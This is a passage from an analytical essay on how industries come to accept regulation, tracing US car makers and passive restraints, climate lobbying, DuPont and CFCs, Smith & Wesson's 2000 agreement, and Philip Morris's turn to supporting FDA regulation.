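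The manufacturers had better arguments than Claybrook's reply suggests. Sales of American-made cars had fallen from 8.3 million in 1979 to 6.2 million in 1981, and 200,000 car workers were unemployed. Richard Arnould and Henry Grabowski, two economists working without sponsorship, found that automatic belts were well worth their cost but that airbags were so expensive that they brought almost no net benefit. Ford had also warned that an airbag could hurt a child sitting too close to it, and passenger airbags later injured and killed children and small adults.

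Still, 1981 is the clearest test of the industry's position in this history. The companies had a real chance of getting the rule repealed, and they campaigned for it, fifteen years after they had stopped fighting the Act. They had not yet spent enough on compliance for the rule to be worth keeping. According to the appeal court that reviewed the repeal, they began to dismantle their passive restraint programmes within hours of it.

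### The State Farm decision and the 1984 rule

The insurer State Farm sued the government over the repeal. Its lawyer had persuaded the chief executive to sue by arguing that passive restraints would save lives and save the company money on claims. In defending the repeal, the safety agency pointed out, with some justice, that State Farm gave no discount for cars with passive restraints. State Farm answered that it expected the rule to reduce its losses but could not yet predict by how much.

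State Farm won in the Supreme Court in June 1983. The Court held that an agency needs as good an explanation for revoking a rule as for making one. All nine justices agreed that Peck should at least have considered requiring airbags alone, since his objection applied only to belts. Justice White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". Five justices also rejected Peck's reasoning about detachable belts. The other four thought that voters who elect a new president can reasonably expect agencies to weigh costs and benefits differently.

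The Court sent the matter back to the Department of Transportation without ordering anyone to install airbags. The department's general counsel, James Burnley, concluded that a better-written justification would not save the repeal. In July 1984 the new secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a rule requiring manufacturers to put passive restraints in 10 per cent of new cars from September 1986, rising in steps to all new cars from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. To count, a state's law had to meet certain conditions, including a fine of at least $25.

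Car makers founded a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for state seat belt laws. The campaign looked like support for regulation, and there were good safety arguments for it. Only about one person in eight wore a belt. The department estimated that belt laws in every state would prevent between 5,920 and 7,510 deaths a year if they raised use to 70 per cent. It estimated that airbags would prevent between 4,410 and 8,960 if people wore lap belts as rarely as before. Belt laws would also reduce deaths much sooner. However, if they raised use only to 40 per cent, they would prevent no more than 3,590 deaths a year.

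Insurers asked why the country could not have both. The campaign counts as opposition to the passive restraint rule under the test of whether a firm's amendments would leave it with any duty, because complete success would have abolished the rule. It would also have returned responsibility to the driver, where the industry had wanted it since the 1930s.

Supporters of airbags responded by lobbying for belt laws written to fail Dole's conditions. New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20. California's legislature added a clause that would cancel its law if the department counted it towards the two-thirds. By November 1985 sixteen states had passed belt laws, most of them compromises between the two campaigns. In September 1986 an appeal court declined to rule on the escape clause yet, but observed that laws covering half the population apparently did not qualify. The industry's campaign had helped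 bring belt laws to much of the country, but the rule it was meant to avoid was still in force.

### Ford's petition and the change in the market

Ford had been moving away from the other companies for some time. In 1983, when most manufacturers were asking the department to abandon passive restraints, Ford proposed that every company be required to fit them in 5 per cent of its cars as a trial. Claybrook called this a delaying tactic. Ford made a more important request in June 1986, when it asked the agency to extend a temporary allowance that counted a car as compliant if it had an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. Ford wanted the extension because it had not yet made passenger airbags safe for children and small cars. In return, it said it would probably put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year.

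The petition was issue-specific lobbying that quickly led to accommodation. Ford was now planning its production around the rule and asking only for more time on one part of it. The agency granted the extension in March 1987 and set it to end in September 1993. General Motors said that with the extension it would build half a million cars with driver airbags by the 1990 model year, and perhaps nearly three million by 1992.

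Advocates disagreed about the petition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported it and suggested the end date. Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety opposed it, arguing that Ford could afford to do all the engineering at once and cared only about profit. Ford had asked the institute not to discuss the plan with either of them before it filed the petition. Private talks that exclude the tougher critics are a warning sign of co-optation. But co-optation also requires that the firm concede little, and Ford was offering driver airbags on a scale that no American company had attempted. Albaum's favourable account calls for some caution because he was on the board that decided to back Ford.

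Customers were also starting to value safety. In 1982 General Motors advertised that it made 15 of the 19 car models with the best injury records, and its vice chairman said the old belief that safety didn't sell was no longer true, if it ever had been. Mercedes-Benz had sold out of its optional driver airbags by the time Dole issued her rule. The rule let manufacturers use automatic belts instead of airbags, and most planned to, but airbags replaced the belts, largely because buyers thought they were safer. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

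Regulation and customer demand each seem to have depended on the other, as Penna and Geels would expect, and their effects are hard to separate. Customer demand helped spread airbags through Europe, Canada and Australia, but only after Americans had tried them. Ford's safety director, Roger Maugh, told the agency in 1986 that airbags would disappear if it did not extend the allowance. He was lobbying, but a company that expected customers to demand airbags whatever the government did would not have made that argument. Peck also deserves some credit because, after rescinding the rule, he helped arrange a government order for 5,000 Ford cars with driver airbags, which kept the technology from being abandoned.

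### How long each step took

Car makers went through the steps twice, first over the Act and then over the rule. The dates below are for the industry as a whole, though Ford usually moved earlier than General Motors.

| Dates | What car makers wanted | Step | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 to April 1966 | No binding federal standards for vehicles | Opposition | About 8 years | Televised hearings, rising deaths and the investigation of Nader |
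| April to September 1966 | Changes to the safety bill | Issue-specific lobbying | 5 months | Passage of the Act |
| About 1970 to 1986 | No passive restraint rule, apart from bargaining in 1980 | Mostly opposition | About 16 years | The State Farm decision, Dole's deadlines and belt laws that did not qualify |
| June 1986 to March 1987 | More time for passenger airbags | Issue-specific lobbying | 9 months | The agency's agreement |
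| From 1987 | Orderly production, then sales | Accommodation | Lasting | |

The last date is the least certain. Geels and Penna place the industry's full change in the late 1980s, while Albaum says car makers opposed passive restraint rules until driver airbags proved popular in the early 1990s. In 1967 the industry seemed to have accommodated safety regulation, but on either account it took more than twenty years after the Act to really accept the law's most important consequence.

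The car makers' opposition lasted for years, but the bargaining that followed took only months. Legislators who see an industry start to negotiate may therefore have little time to decide which clauses matter. In this case, the clause on performance standards mattered for two decades.

### Halted, skipped and cyclical paths

Penna and Geels took their alternatives to the normal order from *A typology of issue evolution* (Bigelow, Fahey and Mahon, 1993), as the extract in *Cyclical path* shows. An issue halts when outside pressure weakens and the industry's resistance grows. *Multi-dimensional struggles in the greening of industry* (Penna and Geels, 2012) found this in American car makers' response to air pollution between 1943 and 1985. Events matched the first three phases well, but then the public lost interest, other issues competed for attention and the industry resisted strongly. Concern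 about air pollution also did little to change which cars people bought. A driver benefits directly from an airbag but shares the benefit of cleaner exhaust with the whole city.

Car safety is their example of the cyclical path, in which an issue moves backwards when attention or political will declines. The return to outright opposition in 1981 fits this description, because it coincided with a new president and a recession rather than new findings about restraints.

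Neither history contains a clear example of an issue that skipped phases. Congress moved fast in 1965 and 1966, but only after a decade of medical evidence and smaller hearings. An issue might skip phases after a disaster, if a legislature banned a product within weeks, before the manufacturer had formed a trade association or promised to regulate itself.

### The method and its limits

Geels and Penna combined statistics with a detailed narrative, a procedure they explain in their later study of car makers and climate change. They count newspaper articles to measure public attention, entries in the official records of Congress and the federal agencies to measure political attention, and patents to measure technical work. They then test for structural breaks, dates when a series starts to behave differently. They compare these breaks with what they know of the main events, and use both to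 divide the history into periods. For the narrative, they rely mostly on books, reports and articles by other people.

These counts are rough, as the authors acknowledge. They do not measure how long the articles were or whether people had begun to understand the problem differently. Nor do they show what executives privately wanted, which one would need to know to tell strategic support from sincere support. Albaum comes closer because he interviewed officials and company staff, but he did so about ten years after the events, and their accounts did not always agree. Peck recalled that he had never discussed the substance of the repeal with other Reagan officials before deciding on it. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed it for the White House budget office, thought the two of them had discussed the issues beforehand.

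A more serious problem is that the history was divided into phases after its outcome was known. Phase 4 allows for both resistance and investment, and the cyclical path allows for reversals, so very little that a car maker did between 1966 and 1987 could have contradicted the model. Penna (2014), in *The co-evolution of societal issues, technologies and industry regimes*, used three cases from the American car industry both to test the model and to improve it, and a history that helped to shape the model can't also independently confirm it.

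Some details are more convincing because they don't depend on where the phases begin and end. In the model, outsiders develop solutions first, and an insurance company did build a safer car in the 1950s. The model also has firms stop acting together when one of them sees an opportunity, as happened when Ford broke away in the 1980s. Ford's 1956 campaign is an awkward exception, since a leading manufacturer tried to sell safety ten years before any law required it.

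Albaum warns that a single case can never establish a generalisation. But a counterexample can disprove one, and the events of 1981 challenge the claim that an industry stops seeking repeal once it has accepted a safety law. That year, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sought the repeal of a rule made under the Act. Defenders of the claim could reply that the companies never tried to repeal the Act itself, but the choice of target may not have been theirs. The Reagan administration preferred to change regulations because Democrats still controlled the House and could have blocked a new law.

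## Comparisons across industries: climate, ozone and firearms

American car makers asked for the repeal of the passive restraint rule in 1981, as soon as a new president offered it. Companies in other industries have also had the chance to seek the repeal of a rule, and those that kept supporting the rule usually stood to lose money if it was repealed.

### Three phases of US climate politics

Vormedal and Meckling tested their theory of business positions by following electric utilities, oil and gas companies and car makers from the mid-1990s to 2020. These industries accounted for at least 56 per cent of US spending on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016.

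To separate sincere from strategic support, they compared each company's position with its assets. They used the share of electricity generated from coal for utilities, the carbon intensity of fuels for oil companies, and the fuel economy of cars for car makers.

| Period | Policies at stake | Electric utilities | Oil and gas companies | Car makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2005 | Kyoto Protocol | Opposition | Opposition | Opposition |
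| 2005–2012 | Cap-and-trade bills, fuel economy standards | Sincere support from the cleanest, strategic support or opposition from the rest | Strategic support from Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, opposition from ExxonMobil and refiners | Opposition, then strategic support |
| 2013–2020 | Clean Power Plan, Paris Agreement, carbon tax, repeal of fuel economy standards | Sincere support from a larger group, strategic support or opposition from the rest | Partly sincere support for a moderate carbon tax from large gas producers | Split over repeal |

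In the first phase, the industries fought the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty limiting greenhouse-gas emissions, through a joint lobby called the Global Climate Coalition. By 2007, many chief executives thought some federal limit was almost inevitable. The Supreme Court had ruled that greenhouse gases counted as pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later announced that it would regulate them if Congress did not. Cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits, looked cheaper than EPA regulation. Jim Rogers, who ran Duke Energy, compared the situation to meeting a parade, where a company could either stand in the way and get walked over or jump in front and pretend to lead.

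Of two utilities that supported cap-and-trade, Vormedal and Meckling coded American Electric Power as strategic and Exelon as sincere. American Electric Power got 84 per cent of its electricity from coal and supported cap-and-trade if the government gave permits away. Exelon got over 90 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants and expected to gain the equivalent of 36 per cent of its operating income from the policy. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. The Obama administration later proposed the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power plants' emissions by 32 per cent from 2005 levels. American Electric Power, which still got 70 per cent of its electricity from coal, returned to opposition.

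Dominion, by contrast, reduced coal from 47.5 per cent of its generation in 2006 to 15 per cent in 2017, and joined a group of utilities that defended the plan in court. After the Trump administration replaced the plan with a weaker one, nine utilities challenged the replacement in court. This is good evidence that their support was sincere, because they spent money defending a rule the government wanted to abandon.

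The coding of oil companies is less convincing. ExxonMobil lobbied against leaving the Paris Agreement and gave $1 million to a campaign for a carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. Vormedal and Meckling point out that such a tax would have helped natural gas take customers from coal, and that Exxon's gas output had grown while its oil output fell. But they also warn that a company may propose a policy because it knows the policy cannot pass. A carbon tax had little chance under Trump. In 2021 Greenpeace UK released secretly filmed remarks by an Exxon lobbyist, who called the company's support for the tax a useful talking point because nobody was going to pass one. Exxon's chief executive disowned the remarks.

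A company's public position may also leave out what its trade association does. For *Business opposition to climate policy*, Downie and Kakenmaster collected 4,000 contracts, worth more than $5 billion, under which trade associations hired lobbying firms, public relations firms and consultants between 2008 and 2024. A researcher who codes only what companies say will miss much of this work.

### Car makers between resistance and change

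Vormedal and Meckling's account suggests that car makers moved steadily until about 2012. Penna and Geels, who studied American car makers' response to climate change from 1979 to 2012, found that this movement stalled. In their five-phase model, the industry went through the first three phases and then spent two periods, 2005 to 2009 and 2009 to 2012, at what they call phase 3½. Companies had invested in electric and hybrid cars but had not committed to selling them in large numbers.

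The carmakers' history shows why investment in a new technology is an unreliable sign that an industry is accommodating regulation. After General Motors announced an electric car in 1990, California's regulators took the announcement as evidence that the technology was ready and required manufacturers to sell zero-emission vehicles. The three big American companies then set up a joint battery consortium, funded mostly by the federal government. According to the studies that Penna and Geels draw on, the consortium improved the companies' reputation and let them control what regulators learned about technical progress. In 1993 the companies joined a second research partnership and obtained a freeze on federal fuel economy standards in exchange. Toyota saw that partnership as a serious threat and developed the Prius hybrid in response.

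Car makers' political positions changed most when they needed the government's help. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, received federal rescues and accepted tighter standards. In 2011 the industry publicly supported a target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. By 2012 car makers were again lobbying against California's zero-emission requirement, which is evidence for Vormedal and Meckling's judgement that their support was strategic. Penna and Geels attribute the stall partly to the financial crisis, which drew public attention away from the climate, and partly to weak demand, with hybrid and electric cars making up only 2 to 3 per cent of sales.

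The first Trump administration offered to relax the 2025 target, and the industry split. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made a deal with California to keep tighter standards. General Motors, Chrysler, Toyota, Nissan and Hyundai sided with the administration. Fuel economy explains only some of this. Chrysler and General Motors had the least efficient fleets, at about 21 miles per gallon, so a weaker target suited them. Nissan and Hyundai had the most efficient, at about 29, so they had reason to want the target kept. Vormedal and Meckling think the two companies feared that Trump would punish them with trade restrictions. If so, they were feigning opposition to a rule that suited them, as Drahos found oil and gas companies doing. Soon after Trump lost the 2020 election, General Motors changed sides.

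### The repeal of vehicle greenhouse-gas rules in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration offered much more than a weaker target. In 2025 the EPA proposed withdrawing its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health, on which its vehicle emission limits depended. It issued the final rule in February 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* explains that the rule removed every federal greenhouse-gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines, along with the related testing, reporting and credit-trading requirements.

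Car makers had appeared to accept these standards. John Bozzella heads the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents the companies that make most vehicles sold in the United States. He stood beside Biden administration officials in 2024 when they launched the latest version. In its September 2025 *Comments on Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards*, the Alliance urged the EPA to rescind the limits, as Vimal (2025) reported, and called the standards for 2027 and later "simply not achievable". When the repeal became final, Bozzella welcomed it, according to the Safe Climate Campaign's *The First Casualty of Trump's Climate Action Repeal* (2026).

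By the signs in the table of steps, a trade body that campaigns for an available repeal is opposing the law. The industry's support in 2024 looks strategic because it ended soon after the political threat did. But Congress had also abolished the tax credit for electric car buyers, which the alliance argued would raise the cars' effective price and could shrink their market share. A company that could have met the limits with the credit might sincerely have found them unworkable without it. The politics and the market changed in the same year, so the repeal can't fully separate the two explanations.

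The industry still asked for some regulation. In *Testimony Before EPA*, Hartrick (2025) told the agency on the alliance's behalf that members wanted a stable regulatory environment and "reasonable, achievable standards", and that they worried about near-term uncertainty. This could be read as accommodation to a milder law, though little of such a law remained at the federal level. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal left the separate fuel economy standards in place, but Congress had already reduced the fine for breaking them to zero.

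A trade association's position also reveals little about how its members differ. Volkswagen sided with California in 2019, a position Vormedal and Meckling coded as sincere, yet it belongs to the alliance that asked for repeal. Either its interests changed, or the association went further than Volkswagen would have gone alone, or the original coding was wrong. Tesla asked the EPA to keep both the finding and the standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla opposes EPA proposal to rescind endangerment finding on greenhouse gases*. Tesla makes only electric cars and had earned large sums selling emission credits to competitors, so its request is what one would expect from sincere support.

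Fossil fuel groups also welcomed the repeal of the vehicle standards. Chemnick, Cama and Lee (2025), in *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits*, found that fossil fuel and car companies almost unanimously supported the repeal in their comments to the EPA. That doesn't show that Exxon or Shell had stopped supporting a carbon tax, since a limit on cars' emissions reduces demand for petrol and does nothing to help gas replace coal. But the groups feared lawsuits over their emissions. In 2011 the Supreme Court had blocked a federal nuisance suit against power companies because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating greenhouse gases. If the EPA no longer has that job, companies may lose that defence, so an industry can prefer a regulator that does little to having none.

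Utilities had less at stake in the final rule because it did not repeal any limits on power plants, so the 2019 court challenge remains the better evidence about them. It shows sincere support, but only from companies that had already replaced much of their coal or had never burned much.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's support for regulating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) lasted much longer than the car makers' support for climate rules. CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

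In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe DuPont's response. The company helped fund research, asked officials to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat. It also warned that businesses tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumer companies stopped using CFCs in aerosols anyway, and federal agencies then banned most of that use. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to resist them. Public interest faded, new estimates of ozone loss were lower, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

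British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFC production. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve production by 2000. DuPont supported the treaty, though it still maintained that the science justified only a cap. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

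DuPont attributes its 1988 phase-out decision to the science. In an earlier position statement, the company explained that it had favoured waiting because the theory predicted slow damage, which left time for research. Some evidence supports this account. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every assumption they tried, and senior managers accepted their advice to cap production. The company made the 1988 decision less than a week after an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont official later testified that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe counter that managers had already worked out the commercial consequences in 1986.

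Fear of American rules explains the timing of the first change better. In 1986 scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole, but EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine building up. One of the DuPont scientists and the director of the industry alliance thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless companies acted. They also knew that a unilateral rule could hurt US producers, who had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market to the aerosol ban while European governments let their own companies continue. DuPont's support for the treaty depended partly on assurances that it would give European producers no advantage.

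DuPont didn't go back to opposing restrictions on CFCs because it stood to profit from the substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins, while DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that unless governments restricted CFCs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that restrictions would raise the price of the CFCs DuPont was still selling. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, argues that DuPont had always meant to control the market for replacements once rules arrived. That is harder to believe because DuPont had stopped funding the research.

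Accounts still differ on how ready the substitutes were. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont identified the leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts DuPont's spending on substitutes at about $70 million in the late 1970s. But Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, rejects the idea that alternatives were available before the treaty. Dugoua's earlier working paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. These findings are compatible, because in 1986 DuPont needed only good reason to think it would develop a finished product before its competitors.

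DuPont's support changed from strategic to sincere within about five years. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. The other large producers also complied, including France's Atochem, which had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Falkner describes how thirteen of them pooled their toxicity tests on new chemicals. DuPont still lobbied over particular clauses and tried unsuccessfully to stop Congress from restricting some of the substitutes.

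Few industries face regulation under conditions as favourable as those for phasing out CFCs. Only a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the chemicals were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so customers had little reason to resist. The Montreal Protocol later covered methyl bromide too, a pesticide for which strawberry and tomato growers had no equally profitable replacement. Growers resisted, and governments repeatedly granted exemptions that delayed its phase-out.

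### Gun makers and the Smith & Wesson agreement

Unlike DuPont's customers, who put up with the change, customers of American gun makers punished a company for making one. In 1976 Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns and ammunition, so the agency cannot order the recall of a faulty pistol as it can with a faulty toaster. Gun makers and their allies have defended that exemption ever since.

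The strongest pressure on gun makers in the late 1990s came from lawsuits. About thirty cities and counties sued the industry over the costs of gun violence, and the Clinton administration threatened a suit on behalf of public housing authorities. On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the country's largest handgun makers, signed an agreement with the administration and several local governments. The company promised to supply locks with its handguns, build locks into new ones within two years, and spend 2 per cent of its revenue on guns that only an authorised user could fire. It also agreed to sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct, which included limits on sales at gun shows. In return, the governments that signed agreed to drop their suits or not bring any.

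The National Rifle Association accused Smith & Wesson of surrendering. Gun owners organised a boycott, some dealers dropped the brand, and the other major manufacturers refused to sign the agreement. Smith & Wesson's sales fell sharply and it laid off workers. Demand for guns was weaker across the industry that year, so the boycott was probably not the only cause. In May 2001 its British owner, Tomkins, sold the company for $15 million plus debts, having paid $112.5 million for it in 1987. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, which removed the threat that had led Smith & Wesson to negotiate.

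The company made its concession strategically, to escape lawsuits. Vormedal and Meckling expect other firms to copy a company that changes sides, but this company's competitors learned not to. A gun maker that could easily afford to fit locks now had a commercial reason to oppose a law requiring them. In Penna and Geels's model, customers complete an industry's change by demanding safer products, but many gun buyers saw the safety measures as a step towards taking their guns away.

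Gun makers have accommodated some laws. Licensed dealers have carried out federal background checks on buyers since the 1990s. The industry's main trade association has campaigned for states to supply better records for the checks, but it has opposed extending them to all private sales. The checks mostly burden dealers and buyers, whereas the Smith & Wesson agreement would have changed how manufacturers designed and sold their guns.

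### Which industries scholars study

Studies of how companies come to accept regulation usually cover industries that governments eventually regulated. This makes acceptance look more common than it is. Suppose legislators propose safety laws for ten industries. Five of the laws pass, and four of the five regulated industries eventually accept them. The other five industries defeat their bills and keep opposing new ones. A historian who studies only the regulated industries will find that 80 per cent accepted regulation, but only 40 per cent of all ten did.

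Part of the difference is a matter of definition, since no company can comply with a law that never passed. But the popular claim is about how industries respond to the prospect of a binding law, before anyone knows whether it will pass. The regulated industries may also have been easier to regulate. Falkner notes that writers often cite the ozone treaty as one of the clearest examples of business influence over an environmental agreement, and Dugoua calls it a rare success. An example chosen for its success can show how industries accommodate regulation, but not how often they do.

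Vormedal and Meckling avoid some of this problem. They include bills that failed and companies that never changed sides, such as the coal-burning utility Southern Company, and they say nobody knows whether the sequence they found applies elsewhere. But their three industries are ones that scholars often study. Vormedal and Skjærseth, in *Industry Interest-Groups and EU Climate Policy*, apply the same distinction between strategic and sincere support to power, car and oil companies in Europe.

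A study's conclusions can also depend on when it ends. Vormedal (2011), in *States and Markets in Global Environmental Governance*, described a "tipping point" at which enough business groups support regulation to make political progress easier, and saw a new set of regulation-friendly associations in place by 2008. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but the Senate never passed the cap-and-trade bill, and in 2025 the car makers' association asked for the repeal of federal emission limits. A history of car makers ending in 2011 would have finished with their support for the 54.5-mile target.

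A fairer study would include every industry that faced a serious safety bill in a chosen period and follow each for the same number of years, whether or not its bill passed. It would also record what companies did each time repeal became possible, because most reversals among car makers came when the presidency changed hands.

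## Internal documents: why Philip Morris came to support tobacco regulation

In 1996 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. From 2000 it lobbied Congress to give the agency that power. Researchers can explain much of the change from the company's internal papers, which record what executives told one another. When they study car makers or utilities, they usually have to infer a company's motives from its assets and behaviour.

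### How the papers became public

Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and 40 other states had followed by the end of 1997. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and Minnesota's case forced the companies to disclose millions of internal documents. The state's settlement in May 1998 also required them to maintain depositories holding 30 million documents (Bloch, Daynard and Roemer 1998). That November the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 more states, which opened further papers to the public. The University of California, San Francisco built a searchable online library of them.

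Internal documents can reveal motives because executives wrote many of them for colleagues rather than for the public. Through the 1980s, tobacco companies denied that nicotine was addictive. The denials alone did not show whether the companies doubted the science or feared the consequences of accepting it. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo in which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Fear of lawsuits was clearly at least part of the reason for the denials.

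McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used the library to investigate the company's change of policy. They retrieved more than 18,000 documents and found about 3,000 of them relevant, mostly from 2000 and 2001. At the time, the library held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004. By 2000, executives also knew that outsiders might read what they wrote. An internal document can also be a sales pitch, as when a consultant tells a client how well a campaign will work.

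### The settlement talks of 1997

Before Philip Morris sought regulation on its own, it joined its competitors in offering to accept limited regulation in exchange for legal protection. In June 1997, state attorneys general and private lawyers announced a proposed "global settlement" with the industry. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and accept limited FDA authority. In return, as a member explained at a U.S. House hearing, they would get immunity from class actions and from punitive damages for past misconduct, and an annual cap on the damages they paid. The settlement required an Act of Congress.

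Matthew Myers, a lawyer at the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, had joined the talks as an adviser to the attorneys general. Colleagues had begged health advocates to stay out, according to the Multinational Monitor. When the talks became public in April, Novelli and Myers (1997) replied in *Tobacco Settlement Talks* that Myers was there to make sure the companies and attorneys general heard the public health community's views. Cancer, heart and medical groups joined the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement About Tobacco Settlement Discussions* (1997), which stressed that taking part did not oblige them to accept any agreement.

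Myers defended himself in a Frontline interview, *Matthew Myers*. He had called tobacco executives "the greatest mass murderers in the history of mankind" and expected the talks to collapse after one afternoon. But he thought the states could lose their lawsuits, and the companies had lost only one case in nearly forty years. He also thought that most attorneys general would settle anyway and that courts were unlikely to order wholesale changes in the industry. Critics also suspected that a clause providing $500 million a year for anti-smoking campaigns would benefit his organisation. Myers said that he had written the clause himself and that his organisation would refuse the money.

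Opponents of the deal thought the companies were offering so much because they knew the lawsuits were starting to succeed. They considered it unjust to give immunity to an industry that had concealed the harm it did, and they expected other industries to ask for the same. Local campaigners, who had won stronger rules in towns and states, feared that industry lobbyists would use a complicated federal bill to preempt those rules. A committee led by C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, concluded that the deal fell far short of sound policy.

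By late 1997 the health groups had formed rival coalitions. ENACT included most of the large national organisations and said it would judge any bill as a whole. Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which grew to more than 350 mostly state and local groups, rejected any special legal protection. In February 1998 the two sides seemed to make peace. California Healthline's *Health Groups Unite Against Immunity* reported that twenty groups, including Myers's, had signed a letter opposing immunity. But Myers told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that it was impossible to promise to ignore a bill that could save millions of lives. Bloch and colleagues add that five ENACT members released their own letter accepting some limited provision on liability.

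Neither account of the split is neutral, since Myers was defending his own conduct and Daynard had promoted lawsuits against tobacco companies for years. Still, the talks don't fit the definition of co-optation well, because the companies offered large concessions in return for what they wanted. The advocates mainly disagreed about whether the companies were asking for too much.

### Why the 1998 bill failed

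President Clinton would not accept the settlement as written, and Senator John McCain's committee produced a harsher bill. The bill would have cost the companies about $516 billion, raised the price of a pack by $1.10 over five years and given the FDA much wider powers. The industry would have got little in return beyond a cap on yearly damages. A White House Domestic Policy Council memo described ENACT as generally supportive of the bill but wanting improvements.

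The companies withdrew from the process in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked the bill as a tax increase. In May the Senate voted to remove the cap, which had been the industry's last reason to want the bill. Senators also attached tax cuts and anti-drug programmes, which made the debate as much about money as about smoking. Clinton had encouraged this in January by announcing how he would spend the proceeds. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than the rules required, and the bill died.

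Bloch and colleagues argue that the health groups wasted time fighting each other. A united movement might have found three more votes, but it could hardly have kept everyone behind one bill, because the companies insisted on legal protection, which Save Lives would not support.

*The "Global Settlement" With the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) later asked whether the 1997 deal had been a missed opportunity or a dead end. The opponents were right that states could win a great deal without granting immunity. The Master Settlement Agreement was worth $206 billion and restricted advertising, and four states had already settled separately for $36 billion in total. Together these settlements came to about two-thirds of the sum offered in 1997. Myers was also right that courts would not deliver everything, since no lawsuit could give the FDA authority over cigarettes. Congress took another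 eleven years to do that.

### What executives told one another

Philip Morris began to reconsider its policy in October 1998, four months after the bill failed, but it had been thinking about product regulation for much longer. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* cites a research executive who worried in 1963 that the FDA's safety category for food additives would not cover substances people inhale. In 1999, while the company was still fighting the FDA in court, an internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on questions such as how to measure reduced harm. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) gives this as an example of companies preparing for regulation while resisting it in public.

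Philip Morris announced its support for some form of regulation soon after the Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco. The ruling removed the threat of the FDA's 1996 rule, so that rule alone probably doesn't explain the company's support. Documents that McDaniel and Malone found suggest that the company was hedging against a stricter law later. Executives thought some regulation was inevitable and expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write a milder law than a future Democratic one would.

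McDaniel and Malone argue that the company's reputation mattered even more. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a plan called Societal Alignment, which aimed to make Philip Morris look like a normal, legitimate corporation. The company's own poll that month found that 50 per cent of adults had an unfavourable image of it, compared with 35 per cent of those who knew it supported FDA regulation. A bad reputation hurt its share price, political influence and staff morale. It could also hurt the company in front of a jury, and Philip Morris later cited its support for regulation when defending itself against a federal racketeering suit.

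Anne Landman, writing for PR Watch, describes a 1998 paper in which company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended seeking regulation for another reason, to preserve the principle that adults may choose to take the inherent risks of smoking. A legal white paper from the same year proposed that the government take over informing smokers about those risks. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) interpret this as an attempt to shift liability away from the company.

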